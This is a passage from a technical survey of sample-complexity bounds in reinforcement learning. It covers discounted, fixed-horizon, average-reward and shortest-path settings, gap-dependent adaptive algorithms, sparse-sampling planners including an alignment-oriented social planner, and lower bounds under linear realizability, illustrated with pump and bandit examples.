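Comparing the constants in the two theorems for fixed sampling at the same accuracy requires setting ε in the lower bound to 27 times the accuracy the learner must reach. The lower bound's constant is then 1/(96·27²), or about 1/70,000, and the upper bound's is 37², or 1,369. The upper bound is therefore about 96 million times the lower one, and the different logarithms widen the gap further.

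Some of the slack in the lower bound comes from how the proof bounds the learner's loss. A learner that always uses the wrong action loses at least ε/9, and allowing for policies that mix actions divides this by another 3. Because the accuracy is squared in the bound, the combined factor of 27 makes the bound 729 times smaller. The proof also overestimates the evidence per draw by a factor of seven or eight when γ is at least 0.9 and ε is small.

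The general bounds are a poor guide to an actual sample budget, as a direct calculation for one pump with γ = 0.9 shows. The calculation uses the survival probabilities from the table above, with three settings, an accuracy of 0.06 and δ = 0.05.

| Calculation | Necessary draws | Sufficient draws |
|---|---|---|
| General theorems for two states and three actions | 65 | 17 billion |
| Direct calculation for this pump and its variants | about 9,000 | about 81,000 |

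The direct lower figure is twice the 4,480 draws per ordinary action. The direct upper figure is for the plug-in approach, where, by the normal approximation, 27,000 draws per setting give the best setting a 95 percent chance of showing the highest survival rate. The 17 billion draws also have to cover problems unlike this pump, so an operator who faces this pump would take about 200,000 times as many draws as needed. An operator who treated 65 draws as the target would have about 22 per setting, and the typical error in each estimated survival probability would be about 0.06, when the difference that matters is 0.005.

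To decide how many samples to collect, an operator can do this kind of calculation for problems that resemble the real one, or run the learner repeatedly on simulated problems with known answers and record how often it fails. The operator can then use the cubic rate to help extrapolate from a short horizon, where these trials need fewer samples, to a longer one.

### A fixed number of steps

Many tasks end after a known number of steps H and do not discount later rewards. If the transition probabilities stay the same at every step, H replaces the effective horizon. In this case, the variance-reduction method of Sidford and colleagues needs on the order of SAH³/ε² draws, ignoring logarithmic factors.

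If the probabilities may change from step to step, the number of samples needed rises to SAH⁴/ε². For example, a worn pump might survive with probability 0.94 in its first week and 0.90 in its tenth, and samples for one week then give no information about another. Treating the week as part of the state multiplies the number of states by H, which raises the growth in samples from H³ to H⁴. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the number of samples by 16 instead of 8.

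Li and colleagues prove that the plain plug-in approach achieves the fourth-power rate for every ε up to H, and cite Domingues and colleagues (2021) for the matching lower bound. An operator who knows that the system does not change over time should use that knowledge, because it reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of H.

### The long-run average

An operator of a system that runs indefinitely may care about its long-run average utility per step. This measure only makes sense if the system can recover, or if all policies end up in the same recoverable set of states. The permanently failing pump eventually fails under every setting, so its long-run average is always 0, and even a policy that wrecks it immediately counts as optimal.

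Suppose that a crew repairs a failed pump with probability 0.5 per step. Under setting 3, the pump then runs 89 percent of the time. Two quantities can replace the horizon:

- The bias span is the greatest advantage of starting in one state rather than another, measured in total utility after subtracting the long-run average. Starting with a running pump instead of a failed one is worth 1.8 under setting 3.
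- The diameter is the expected time of the slowest necessary trip between two states, when the learner makes each trip as fast as it can. A repair takes 2 steps on average. Getting from running to failed takes 10 steps even under setting 2, the worst one, so the diameter is 10.

The bias span is never larger than the diameter. In this example it is much smaller, because the time needed to break the pump on purpose does not affect how well the pump can perform.

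Zurek and Chen show that fixed sampling requires on the order of the bias span times SA·log(SA/δ)/ε² draws, and that this many are enough, provided the span is at least 1. For systems with a limited diameter, the same holds with the diameter in place of the span. The constants proved for the lower and upper bounds in the diameter version again differ by a factor of about 10⁸.

The growth is linear because ε now measures the loss per step, which adds up to a total discounted loss of ε/(1−γ). A refined version of Zurek and Chen's discounted bound replaces one of the three horizon factors with the span of the optimal values, and the other two cancel when accuracy is measured per step. The same effect appeared in the pump comparison, where relaxing the accuracy in proportion to the horizon reduced a factor of 1,163 to 11.

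To reach the span-based rate, the learner solves a discounted problem whose effective horizon grows with the square root of the number of draws. Choosing that horizon requires an upper bound on the span in advance. Without one, the learner can skip the discounting and directly find the best long-run policy for the estimated problem, but its guarantee then depends on the diameter.

### Reaching a goal at least cost

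In a stochastic shortest path problem, the learner has to reach a goal state at the lowest expected total cost. There is no discount and no fixed number of steps, so the horizon is however long the policy takes to reach the goal. Discounted problems are a special case in which each step ends the run with probability 1−γ.

Let B be the expected cost of the best policy from the worst starting state, and c the smallest cost of any step. The best policy then takes at most B/c steps on average. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026; previously cited as a 2021 paper) gave the first upper bound on the number of samples needed for this problem. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order B³SA/(cε²) times the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni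 and colleagues, 2022) removed the last factor and proved that the remaining B³SA/(cε²) is also necessary.

The bound can be written as (B/c)·B²SA/ε², where B/c is the longest time the best policy could take. This factor appears even if the best policy actually takes far less time. Suppose a robot has one fast route that takes about 10 steps at a cost of 1 each, and several slow routes that take about 1,000 steps at a cost of 0.01 each. All the routes cost about 10, and the fast one is slightly cheaper. To be sure that it is cheaper, the learner has to check that none of the slow routes is a little quicker than it seems. Estimating a slow route's cost to within about 1 takes roughly 100 arrivals at the goal, at 1,000 draws each, so the learner spends most of its samples on routes it will never use.

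As c approaches 0, the bound grows without limit. Tarbouriech and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether any finite number of samples is enough when some steps have zero cost. Chen and colleagues then gave an example in which no finite number is enough.

In their example the learner can pay 1/2 to go straight to the goal, or wait at no cost. Consider any learner that draws at most n samples, and two versions of the problem:

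- In the bad version, each step of waiting has a probability 1/n of leading to a state where the learner must pay 1 to reach the goal. Waiting then costs 1 in the end, and paying 1/2 at once is better.
- In the good version, each step of waiting has a probability 1/n of leading to the goal for free. Waiting then costs nothing.

With n draws, the learner has about a 37 percent chance of seeing only uneventful waiting, in either version. It must then answer without evidence, and whichever answer it prefers is wrong in one of the two versions. It therefore has at least about an 18 percent chance of failing in one of them, and the mistake lowers the value by 1/2. Drawing more samples does not help, because for every n there is a pair of versions in which the decisive event is even rarer. This cannot happen in a discounted problem, because events that far in the future hardly affect the value.

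The difficulty comes from having to commit to one policy. Chen and colleagues point out that a learner that acts repeatedly and is judged by its accumulated cost can keep its total excess cost bounded even when some steps have zero cost, because it can change its policy partway through a run.

A learner that must commit to a policy needs some limit on time. If the best policy is known to reach the goal within T steps on average, T replaces B/c in the bound whenever T is smaller. The operator can also ask only for a policy that does nearly as well as the best policy whose average time is at most T. This requires on the order of T·B²SA/ε² samples when steps can have zero cost, where B is now the cost of that best time-limited policy. Adding a small cost to every step also works, but it changes which policy is best, and the number of samples grows in inverse proportion to the added cost.

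## The range of utilities and the gap between actions

All the sample counts so far assume that one step yields a utility between 0 and 1. Suppose each step instead earns the pump's operator 500 euros if the pump is running and costs 200 euros if it has failed. The utility range ΔU is then 700 euros. Adding 200 euros to every step raises the value of every policy by 2,000 euros at γ = 0.9, so the differences between policies don't change. Dividing the shifted utilities by 700 then restores the original utilities of 1 for a running pump and 0 for a failed one.

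The same rescaling, applied to the tolerance as well, works for every discounted problem. The cubic worst-case bound becomes

SA·log(SA/δ)·(ΔU/ε)²/(1−γ)³,

so the tolerance and the range matter only through their ratio. If the range doubles and the tolerance stays the same, the number of samples quadruples. The shift by a constant requires that all policies run for equally long. In a problem that ends when the learner reaches a goal, a bonus on every step would favour slow policies.

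### Comparing papers that use different scales

Many papers scale utilities so that the total over the whole horizon, rather than each step, is at most 1, usually by capping each step at 1/h, where h is the effective horizon. Then ΔU = 1/h, and the number of samples grows as h/ε² instead of h³/ε². The problem is no easier, because ε is now a fraction of the largest possible total. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 1 on the per-step scale is a tolerance of 0.01 on the total scale, and both expressions give a million.

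Papers also differ in whether they count simulator calls or episodes, which are complete runs of H steps from a starting state. The table shows the worst-case growth in these counts for problems with a fixed number of steps, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Largest utility per step | Unit of the count | Transitions stay the same | Transitions may change at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulator calls | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁴/ε² |
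| 1 | Episodes | SAH²/ε² | SAH³/ε² |
| 1/H | Simulator calls | SAH/ε² | SAH²/ε² |
| 1/H | Episodes | SA/ε² | SAH/ε² |

For instance, *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) cites the lower bound by Domingues and colleagues as SAH³/ε². This is the same fourth-power bound as in the discussion of fixed horizons, but counted in episodes.

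### When only the total is bounded

Capping the utility of every step at 1/H is stricter than capping the total at 1. A delivery robot that earns 1 on arrival and nothing before meets the cap on the total but exceeds the cap on each step. An algorithm designed for evenly spread utilities can still handle the robot if it allows for a utility of 1 at any step, but this puts the factor of H² back into the number of episodes it needs. Jiang and Agarwal argued in 2018 that only the total should be capped, and conjectured that the number of episodes would then have to grow polynomially with H.

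A pump that earns 1 only if it survives all H steps shows why this need not be so. Suppose it fails with probability 1/H per step, which gives it about a 37 percent chance of surviving the run. A batch of H simulator calls then contains one failure on average, so 100 batches contain about 100 failures. That is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10 percent, and therefore the chance of survival to within about 4 percentage points. The number of batches needed doesn't depend on H, although 100 batches take 10,000 calls for H = 100 and a million for H = 10,000.

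Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only as a power of log H. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) then removed the dependence on H. Its algorithm needs (SA)^O(S)·log(1/δ)/ε⁵ episodes, where O(S) is a constant multiple of the number of states.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states because the learner has to reach those states. The best policy for a fixed number of steps may choose different actions in the same state at different times, and there are A^(SH) such policies. Li, Wang and Yang show that the A^S policies that ignore the time are enough for collecting data, but their algorithm has to try all of them. For a learner with a simulator, they prove a polynomial bound of order S⁶A⁴·log(1/δ)/ε³ batches of H calls each, so the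 total number of calls still grows in proportion to H. No algorithm can avoid this, since an event that happens once in H steps takes about H draws to observe.

Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, made the episode bound polynomial as well. Their algorithm uses one policy to reach a chosen state and another to sample a chosen action there. It selects these policies based on earlier samples instead of trying every policy in turn. It needs on the order of S⁹A³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors in S, A and 1/ε.

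This settles a theoretical question, but the algorithm's sample bound is too large to make it a practical choice. With ten states, five actions and ε = 0.1, the expression S⁹A³/ε² is about 10¹³. For an earlier algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, the corresponding expression is SA/ε² + S²A/ε, multiplied by a power of log H and other logarithms. The sum before multiplication is 10,000. If the power of log H were three, the horizon-free bound would be smaller only if H had more than 400 digits.

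### One close rival and nine poor actions

The ratio ΔU/ε describes how precise the learner has to be, and the action gaps determine how hard that precision is to reach. A few draws are enough to reject an action that is far worse than the best, and confusing two actions that differ by much less than the tolerance does little harm. The hardest gaps to handle are between these extremes, and worst-case proofs give every rival action a gap in that range. In the bandit with ten actions, each of the nine rivals was exactly ε below the baseline. In the survival problems, the action gaps are of order (1−γ)ε.

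These problems are artificial in that their worst-case transition probabilities have to depend on ε and γ, as Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020) point out in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*. In a real system, the gaps do not shrink when the operator asks for more accuracy. Al Marjani and Proutiere also note that equal sampling is enough to match the worst-case bound, so matching the bound does not show that a learner takes any advantage of an easy problem.

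Suppose a bandit has a baseline that succeeds with probability 0.55, one close rival at 0.50 and nine poor actions at 0.15. As before, the learner must return an action less than 0.05 below the best, with δ = 0.05. For every action other than the baseline, it has to rule out a success probability of 0.60. This takes 130 draws for the close rival. Each draw of a poor action provides kl(0.15, 0.60) = 0.43 of evidence, 21 times as much as a draw of the close rival. In the earlier example, the learner knew the baseline's success probability. If it doesn't, it also has to rule out a success probability of only 0.45 for the baseline.

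| Action | Necessary draws per action | Necessary draws in total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 132 | 132 |
| Close rival | 130 | 130 |
| Nine poor actions | 6.1 | 55 |
| All eleven | | 317 |

The nine poor actions make up most of the list but account for only a sixth of the draws. If there were ten close rivals, the total would be 1,430.

To make an action with gap Δ better than the baseline by ε, a variant has to raise its value by Δ + ε, and the evidence per draw grows roughly with the square of that change. Since Δ + ε lies between max(Δ, ε) and twice that, the factor A/ε² in the worst-case bound becomes, up to constants,

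the sum over all actions a of 1/max(Δₐ, ε)².

The ε in this expression limits the number of samples that a near-tie requires. If the learner has to find the exact best action, the terms are 1/Δₐ² and grow without limit as another action's utility approaches the best. Al-Marjani and colleagues warn that a learner that must be reliable on every problem may never be able to stop when there is an exact tie.

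### Allocating the draws

The bandit calculation changes only one action at a time, so its lower bound is too low. Suppose a learner must identify the better of two actions with success rates 0.55 and 0.50. If a variant could change only one of them, about 530 draws of each action, or 1,060 in total, would meet the bound. But a variant can also lower the better action's rate and raise the other's until they cross at 0.525. Each change is then half as large and each draw provides about a quarter as much evidence, so the learner needs about 2,110 draws in total if it divides them equally. If it spends 90 percent of its draws on the better action, it needs about 5,900, because the variant that is hardest to rule out then changes mainly the action it has sampled less.

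Al Marjani and Proutiere apply this reasoning to discounted MDPs with a simulator. Write ω(s,a) for the share of draws that the learner gives to action a in state s. For any alternative problem with a different best policy, the average evidence per draw is the sum of ω(s,a) times the KL divergence at (s,a). The learner's shares are only as good as this sum for the alternative that is hardest to rule out. Let 1/T* be the largest value of that minimum over all possible shares. Then every learner that identifies the exact best policy with probability at least 1−δ needs, on average, at least

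T*·kl(δ, 1−δ)

draws. T* depends on the particular problem. Unlike the worst-case bound, this one applies to every problem with a unique best policy, provided that the learner is also reliable on all the others.

A rejected action can become the best one in more ways in an MDP than in a bandit. Its own outcomes can improve, or something can change in a state that the system reaches later. Al Marjani and Proutiere show that all these changes together must make up for the action gap, which is why large gaps make a problem easy. They also show that the best shares of samples are probably very hard to compute. In a bandit, if an action is the best in two problems, it is also the best in the problem halfway between them. They construct a two-state MDP where this fails, so standard convex optimization methods no longer apply.

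### What an adaptive learner can achieve

In *Almost Horizon-Free Structure-Aware Best Policy Identification with a Generative Model*, Zanette, Kochenderfer and Brunskill (2019) had already given a sufficient number that depends on the gaps. Let D be the larger of the action gap Δ and (1−γ)ε, and let σ² be the variance of the immediate utility plus γ² times the variance of the next state's optimal value. According to Al-Marjani and colleagues, the number of draws for each state and action is then of the order of the smaller of

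1/((1−γ)³ε²) and σ²/D² + 1/((1−γ)D),

multiplied by log(1/δ) and further logarithms. The first expression is the worst case, so the bound never grows faster than that. The second depends on the horizon mainly through the scale of the values. For the three settings of the original pump, the smaller expression takes these values:

| Setting | Action gap | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 270 | 270 |
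| 2 | 0.23 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 (best) | 0 | 970 | 79,000 |
| Worst case, per setting | | 4,000 | 400,000 |

As ε shrinks, the numbers for settings 1 and 2 stop growing once (1−γ)ε is below their gaps. The number for setting 3 keeps growing, although further draws are pointless once the learner has rejected the other two. Al Marjani and Proutiere avoid this growth by replacing ε with the smallest gap in the problem. They derive an explicit upper limit U on T* and shares that achieve it. A rejected action's share is roughly proportional to the variance of the next state's value divided by the square of the action's gap. The best action in each state needs more draws as the horizon grows, because errors in its estimate accumulate.

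An obvious objection is that nobody knows the gaps before solving the problem, so an operator can't calculate these numbers in advance. The learner doesn't have to know them, however, since it can estimate them while it samples. Al Marjani and Proutiere's algorithm, KLB-TS, proceeds as follows:

1. Draw every state and action once and estimate the transition probabilities and utilities.
2. Compute the best policy and the gaps for the estimated problem, and from them the share of draws that each state and action should get.
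3. Draw the state and action that are furthest behind their share. Very small shares are first raised to a minimum, so that an unlucky early estimate cannot leave an action neglected.
4. Stop if the data rule out, at the required confidence, every problem with a different best policy. Otherwise, update the estimates and return to step 2.

The test in step 4 keeps the probability of returning a wrong policy below δ whatever the gaps are, so poor early estimates of the gaps waste draws but do not make the learner less reliable.

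The savings are less certain. Al Marjani and Proutiere prove that KLB-TS needs at most about 4U·log(1/δ) draws, but only in the limit as δ approaches 0. In their experiments on two small random problems, it needed more than that at ordinary values of δ and matched the formula only at δ = 10⁻¹⁴.

BESPOKE, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, has a different weakness in its opening phase, which takes a fixed number of draws for every state and action. In the same experiments, this phase accounted for more than 99 percent of the algorithm's draws. Under Al Marjani and Proutiere's formula, it takes about 380 million draws per setting for the pump with δ = 0.05. Zurek and Chen's guarantee for the plug-in approach, which is not adaptive, requires about 41 million per setting to reach ε = 0.5. BESPOKE's opening phase does not grow as ε shrinks, so for this pump BESPOKE could need fewer draws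 than that guarantee requires only at tolerances below about 0.17.

The operator also cannot know in advance when an adaptive learner will finish. If the simulator budget runs out before the stopping test succeeds, the operator has an estimated best policy without the guarantee. To be sure of a guarantee within a fixed budget, the operator has to plan for the worst case or have independent reason to believe the gaps are not too small.

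### Gaps when the learner cannot choose its state

Without a simulator, the difficulty of a problem also depends on how easily the learner can reach each state. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a state with a tiny gap therefore adds to the sample count only in proportion to how often any policy visits it. This applies to a learner that has to do well from a given starting state, rather than from every state.

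Al-Marjani and colleagues proved the first lower bound of this kind for any tolerance ε and any MDP with a fixed number of steps. It compares whole policies instead of single actions. For each rival policy, the necessary number of episodes depends on how differently the rival and the returned policy visit states and actions, how often the learner visits those states and actions while exploring, and how much worse the rival performs over the whole episode. If two policies behave identically for the first nine of ten steps, only the last step helps distinguish them.

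The PEDEL algorithm comes within a factor of order H⁵ of this bound, plus a term of at most order H⁶/ε². It works by listing every policy, and a problem with two states, three actions and ten steps has about 3.5 billion. Al-Marjani and colleagues therefore asked whether any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time could come close to the bound.

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) describes an algorithm called PIPS that, for tabular problems, replaces the search through all alternatives with random sampling. PIPS keeps a probability distribution over the problems that could have produced the data. Before each episode, it computes the best policy for its current estimate, then draws problems from a widened version of the distribution until it finds one in which a different policy is best. It uses that problem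 to decide where to explore. An episode takes on the order of S²AH operations, and as δ approaches 0 the number of episodes approaches the lower bound for the problem at hand.

The proof covers learners that must find the exact best policy, and it assumes that this policy is unique. Kone and Jamieson propose a modified algorithm for ε > 0. The experiments with KLB-TS showed that the restriction to small δ also matters.

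### Small gaps and large harms

Two actions can have almost the same expected value and carry very different risks. Suppose a cautious action always yields 0.995, while a risky one yields 1 unless there is an accident, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance and yields 0. The risky action has an expected value of 0.999, which is 0.004 higher. A learner with a tolerance of 0.05 may return either action, while a learner that identifies the exact best action returns the risky one.

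A learner that samples according to the gaps may miss the accidents. In the bandit with one close rival, the bound requires 132 draws of the baseline. If the baseline caused an accident once in a thousand uses, the learner would have an 88 percent chance of seeing none in that many draws.

The operator can make the gap reflect the harm by giving the accident a utility of −100. The risky action then has an expected utility of 0.899, which is 0.096 below the cautious one. The width of the utility range grows from 1 to 101, which raises the worst-case number of samples by a factor of about 10,000 if the tolerance stays the same. The actual increase is much smaller, because accidents are rare and the variance of the risky action's outcomes is only about 10. Estimating the action's value to within about half the gap takes roughly 4,400 draws, which include four or five accidents on average.

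This approach requires the operator to decide how many units of ordinary utility to subtract for an accident. An operator who can only say what chance of an accident is acceptable has to impose that limit separately. The learner then has to estimate the accident rate itself, no matter how close the two actions are in value.

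## Planning when there are too many states to list

Except in the bandit case, every sample count so far grows at least in proportion to the number of states, which makes it impractical for most large systems. A plant with 100 pumps, each at one of ten levels of wear, has 10¹⁰⁰ states, so even one simulator call per state is impossible. If a state includes a continuous quantity such as temperature, the number of states is infinite.

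However, the operator can act without a complete policy by choosing an action for the plant's current state and repeating the calculation after each step. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the number of simulator calls per decision need not depend on the number of states, though it grows exponentially with the horizon.

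### Sampling the futures of one state

Their algorithm, sparse sampling, builds a tree of possible futures:

1. Start from the current state. For each of the A actions, call the simulator C times and record the next states.
2. Do the same from each recorded state, and continue until the tree is H steps deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of 0.
4. Work back up the tree. An action's estimated value is its utility plus γ times the average estimated value of its C sampled next states. A state's estimated value is that of its best action.
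5. Take the action with the highest estimate in the current state, and build a new tree after the next step.

Each state in the tree has A·C successors, so the cost is of the order (AC)^H calls.

With 10¹⁰⁰ possible next states, C draws give very little information about the individual transition probabilities, but the planner only needs the average value of the next state. The error of a sample average depends on the number of draws and the range of the values, not on the number of states, just as a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

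Errors do pass from one layer to the next. Suppose that sampling adds an error of at most λ in each layer, and that the estimates one layer down are off by at most α. The estimates above them are then off by at most γ(λ + α). Discounting shrinks the inherited error at every step up the tree, so for utilities between 0 and 1 the error at the top is at most

λ/(1−γ) + γ^H/(1−γ).

More draws reduce the first term and a deeper tree reduces the second.

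All the averages in the tree have to be accurate at once, and there are up to about (AC)^H of them. The chance that a given average is off by more than λ falls exponentially with C, while the number of averages grows only as a power of C, so for a fixed λ, C has to grow only slightly faster than H. Kearns and colleagues set λ to (1−γ)²ε/4, which makes the required depth the effective horizon times a logarithm. The resulting policy is ε-optimal in every state. There is no separate failure probability δ because the policy's value already averages over the planner's occasional mistakes.

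For the pump with three settings, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the sparse sampling formulas give a depth of 79 and about 56 billion draws per action, or roughly 10⁸⁸⁷ simulator calls in total. Zurek and Chen's guarantee for the plug-in approach requires about 62 million calls for the same accuracy with δ = 0.05, and it covers both states. Sparse sampling makes sense only when the states can't be listed.

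Many of these calls sample the same two states repeatedly. Kearns and colleagues show that the planner can merge copies of a state within a layer, so that no layer is larger than the number of reachable states. For the pump, this reduces the number of calls to about 26 trillion. In a problem where states rarely repeat, the planner can instead draw fewer samples in the deeper layers, where discounting makes errors matter less. Using γ^(2i)·C draws at depth i reduces the running time to about its square root, but that only lowers 10⁸⁸⁷ to about 10⁴⁴³.

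### A reward hidden in a tree

No planner can avoid exponential growth on every problem. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H, where the two actions lead with certainty to the left and right branches. One randomly chosen leaf gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0, including the permanent state that follows the leaves.

A tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, and with γ = 0.9 the reward is worth 0.12 at the root. Only calls at the leaves give information about where the reward is, and each call tests one leaf. A planner that tests 100,000 leaves before its first move finds the reward about 10 percent of the time. Otherwise it has to guess a branch, and each branch contains only half of the leaves, so its first move is right with a probability of at most 0.6. Averaged over all positions of the reward, it loses at least 0.4 × 0.12, or nearly 0.05.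 So no planner limited to 100,000 calls can stay within a tolerance of 0.04 for every position.

The tree can be about log(1/ε)/log(1/γ) steps deep before discounting makes the reward too small to matter. At that depth, the number of calls needed is of the order

2^H = (1/ε)^(1/log₂(1/γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁶⁹.

The survival problems behind the cubic bound were hard because the learner had to detect small differences between probabilities. There is no randomness in the tree's transitions, and one call is enough to test a leaf. The difficulty is that there are so many leaves. The tree also has about 2^(H+1) states, so a method whose cost is proportional to the number of states would do no better. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, cite a general version of this result by Krishnamurthy and colleagues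 from 2016. When the learner has to match the best policy in a class Π, the worst case over classes requires on the order of

min(A^H, SA, |Π|)/ε²

samples, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. With an unrestricted class, a planner can avoid a cost that grows with the number of states or one that grows exponentially with the horizon, but it cannot always avoid both.

The two bounds of Kearns and colleagues do not match. For a fixed γ, the lower bound grows as a fixed power of 1/ε, while the number of simulator calls sparse sampling makes grows as a power of 1/ε whose exponent increases with log(1/ε). In 2002 they listed closing this gap as an open problem.

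### A planner for a whole society

Berdoz and Wattenhofer adapt sparse sampling to decisions made on behalf of a society. Each state describes all the members of the society and their environment, so there are too many states to list. The social utility of a state aggregates the individuals' utilities, for instance by averaging them. A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected discounted sum of social utilities is within ε of the best achievable.

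Their planner also has to estimate the immediate utility of an action, which depends on the next state and on how people would rate that state. For each action, it therefore uses K draws to estimate the immediate utility and another C draws to estimate the value of what follows. A sample of n people rates the simulated states.

Their Theorem 3 gives conditions under which this planner is probably approximately aligned. It allows for some inaccuracy in the simulator, but with a perfect one the conditions reduce to the following. Choose a number of steps k, and let

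β = (1−γ)²ε/8 − (1−γ)γ^k·ΔU/8.

The planner then needs

- a depth H of at least log(ΔU/β)/log(1/γ),
- K ≥ (ΔU/β)²·[(H−1)·log((H−1)·A·(ΔU/β)²) + log(24k/δ)] utility draws,
- C ≥ K·γ²/(1−γ)² transition draws.

The number k is how many of the planner's decisions must be based on accurate estimates for the proof to work. After k steps the proof uses the worst case, a loss of at most γ^k·ΔU/(1−γ), so k must be large enough to keep this loss below ε. The quantity β is the error allowed for each of four approximations: asking only some of the people, averaging over K utility draws, averaging over C transition draws, and stopping at depth H. C differs from K because the value of the future has a range of ΔU/(1−γ) instead of ΔU, and is multiplied by γ.

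Suppose there are two actions, γ = 0.5 (an effective horizon of only two steps), ΔU = 1, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and k = 10. Then β is 0.00619 and log₂(1/β) is 7.3, so the depth is 8. The factor (ΔU/β)² is about 26,100 and the bracket in the condition for K is 98, so K is about 2.56 million. C equals K because γ/(1−γ) is 1.

Each state above the bottom of the tree has 2 × 2.56 million = 5.12 million successors. After seven steps, the tree has (5.12 million)⁷, or about 10⁴⁷, states. The planner must estimate the immediate utility of both actions in each of them, which brings the total to about 5 × 10⁵³ simulator calls for a single decision. A computer that made 10¹⁸ calls per second would need about 10²⁸ years.

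The table shows how the requirements respond to changes in the example.

| Change to the example | Depth H | Utility draws K | Transition draws C | States in the last layer to be evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.56 million | 2.56 million | 9 × 10⁴⁶ |
| δ = 0.001 | 8 | 2.66 million | 2.66 million | 1 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 20 actions | 8 | 2.98 million | 2.98 million | 3 × 10⁵⁴ |
| ε = 0.1, or ΔU = 2 | 9 | 13.1 million | 13.1 million | 2 × 10⁵⁹ |
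| γ = 0.9 and k = 100 | 79 | 27 billion | 2.2 trillion | 10⁹⁸⁶ |

The condition on K alone greatly understates the effect of adding actions. Ten times as many actions increase K by only 16 percent, because A appears inside a logarithm. But the size of the tree contains a factor of A⁷, which grows by a factor of 10⁷, and the increase in C contributes another factor of about 3.

One step in the published proof uses K where it should use C. The error matters only when γ is above 0.5. With the correction, the proof's condition still holds for the last row of the table, because the formula for K leaves some slack.

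The number of raters is also large. If the social utility is the average over ten million people, about 3.4 million of them have to rate the simulated states. The theorem does not cover a social utility that depends only on the worst-off person, because a random sample could easily miss that person.

This planner needs at most these numbers of calls, and a better planner might need fewer. At γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the hidden reward gives a lower bound on the order of 5 calls, so the best possible planner could need anywhere from about 5 to 5 × 10⁵³. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set out to show that an approximately aligned policy exists that needs a number of simulator calls independent of the number of states. They expect this number to be hard to reduce when γ is close to 1, and the lower bound from the hidden reward supports that expectation if the planner has to handle every problem.

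### What a shorter or thinner tree would require

Many real problems have features that the planner can use to shrink the tree. Nearly all of the example tree's size comes from averaging over random outcomes. If every action had a deterministic outcome, one draw per action would be enough, and the tree would have 2⁸ = 256 leaves.

A rough estimate of how good each state is would also help. Kearns and colleagues suggest putting such estimates at the bottom of the tree in place of the zeros. In the example, a zero can be wrong by as much as 2. If the operator had estimates that were never off by more than 0.125, the tree could be four layers shallower, and its last layer would have about 10²⁰ states instead of 10⁴⁷. The strength of the guarantee depends on the bound on the estimates' error. Chess programs also do this when they search a few moves ahead and then score the position.

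### Values that are linear in known features

The planner might also be able to describe every state and action by a short list of numbers. For the plant with 100 pumps, the list could include the number of pumps at each level of wear and the number that the action would repair. Let φ₁(s,a), ..., φ_d(s,a) be d such features, which the planner can compute. The optimal action values are linear in the features if there are fixed weights θ₁, ..., θ_d such that

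Q*(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + ... + θ_dφ_d(s,a)

for every state and action. A planner that knew the weights could find the best action in any state without further sampling. Only d numbers are unknown, so it would be natural to expect that a number of samples polynomial in d and H is enough.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) proved otherwise in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. With a fixed number of steps H, every reliable planner needs a number of simulator calls that is, in the worst case, exponential in the smaller of d and H. In discounted problems, the number is exponential in d.

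The simulator returns next states and utilities, but not optimal values. To measure Q*(s,a), the planner would have to act optimally after taking a, which it has not yet learned to do. It can instead fit the weights one step at a time, working backwards from the last step, but each fit can magnify the errors of the previous one. Weisz and colleagues show that this method succeeds with on the order of H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² simulator calls, ignoring logarithmic factors. That number does not depend on the number of states or actions, but it is exponential in the horizon.

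The problems in their proof have exponentially many actions, which left open whether planning is easier with only a few. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2022) showed in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability of Optimal Value Functions* that an exponential lower bound already holds when the number of actions is of the order of the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2). With d = 10,000 features and H = 100 steps, both equal 10. The bound holds if the optimal action values Q* are linear in the features, if the optimal state values V* are, and even if both are linear in every state that the planner can reach from its starting state.

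Other assumptions do bring the number of samples down to a polynomial:

- **The state values V\* are linear and the number of actions is a small constant.** Weisz, Amortila, Janzer and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability of the Optimal State-value Function*, give a planner for this case. The power of d and H in its cost grows with the number of actions, so "polynomial" is a useful description only if there are very few.
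- **Both V\* and Q\* are linear in every state, including those that the planner cannot reach.** Du and colleagues (2021) prove a polynomial bound for this case in *Bilinear Classes*.
- **The action values of every policy are linear, and not just those of the best one.** Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) cover this case in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*. The planner can estimate the weights for its current policy by running that policy in the simulator, and then improve the policy. It never has to measure an optimal value directly.

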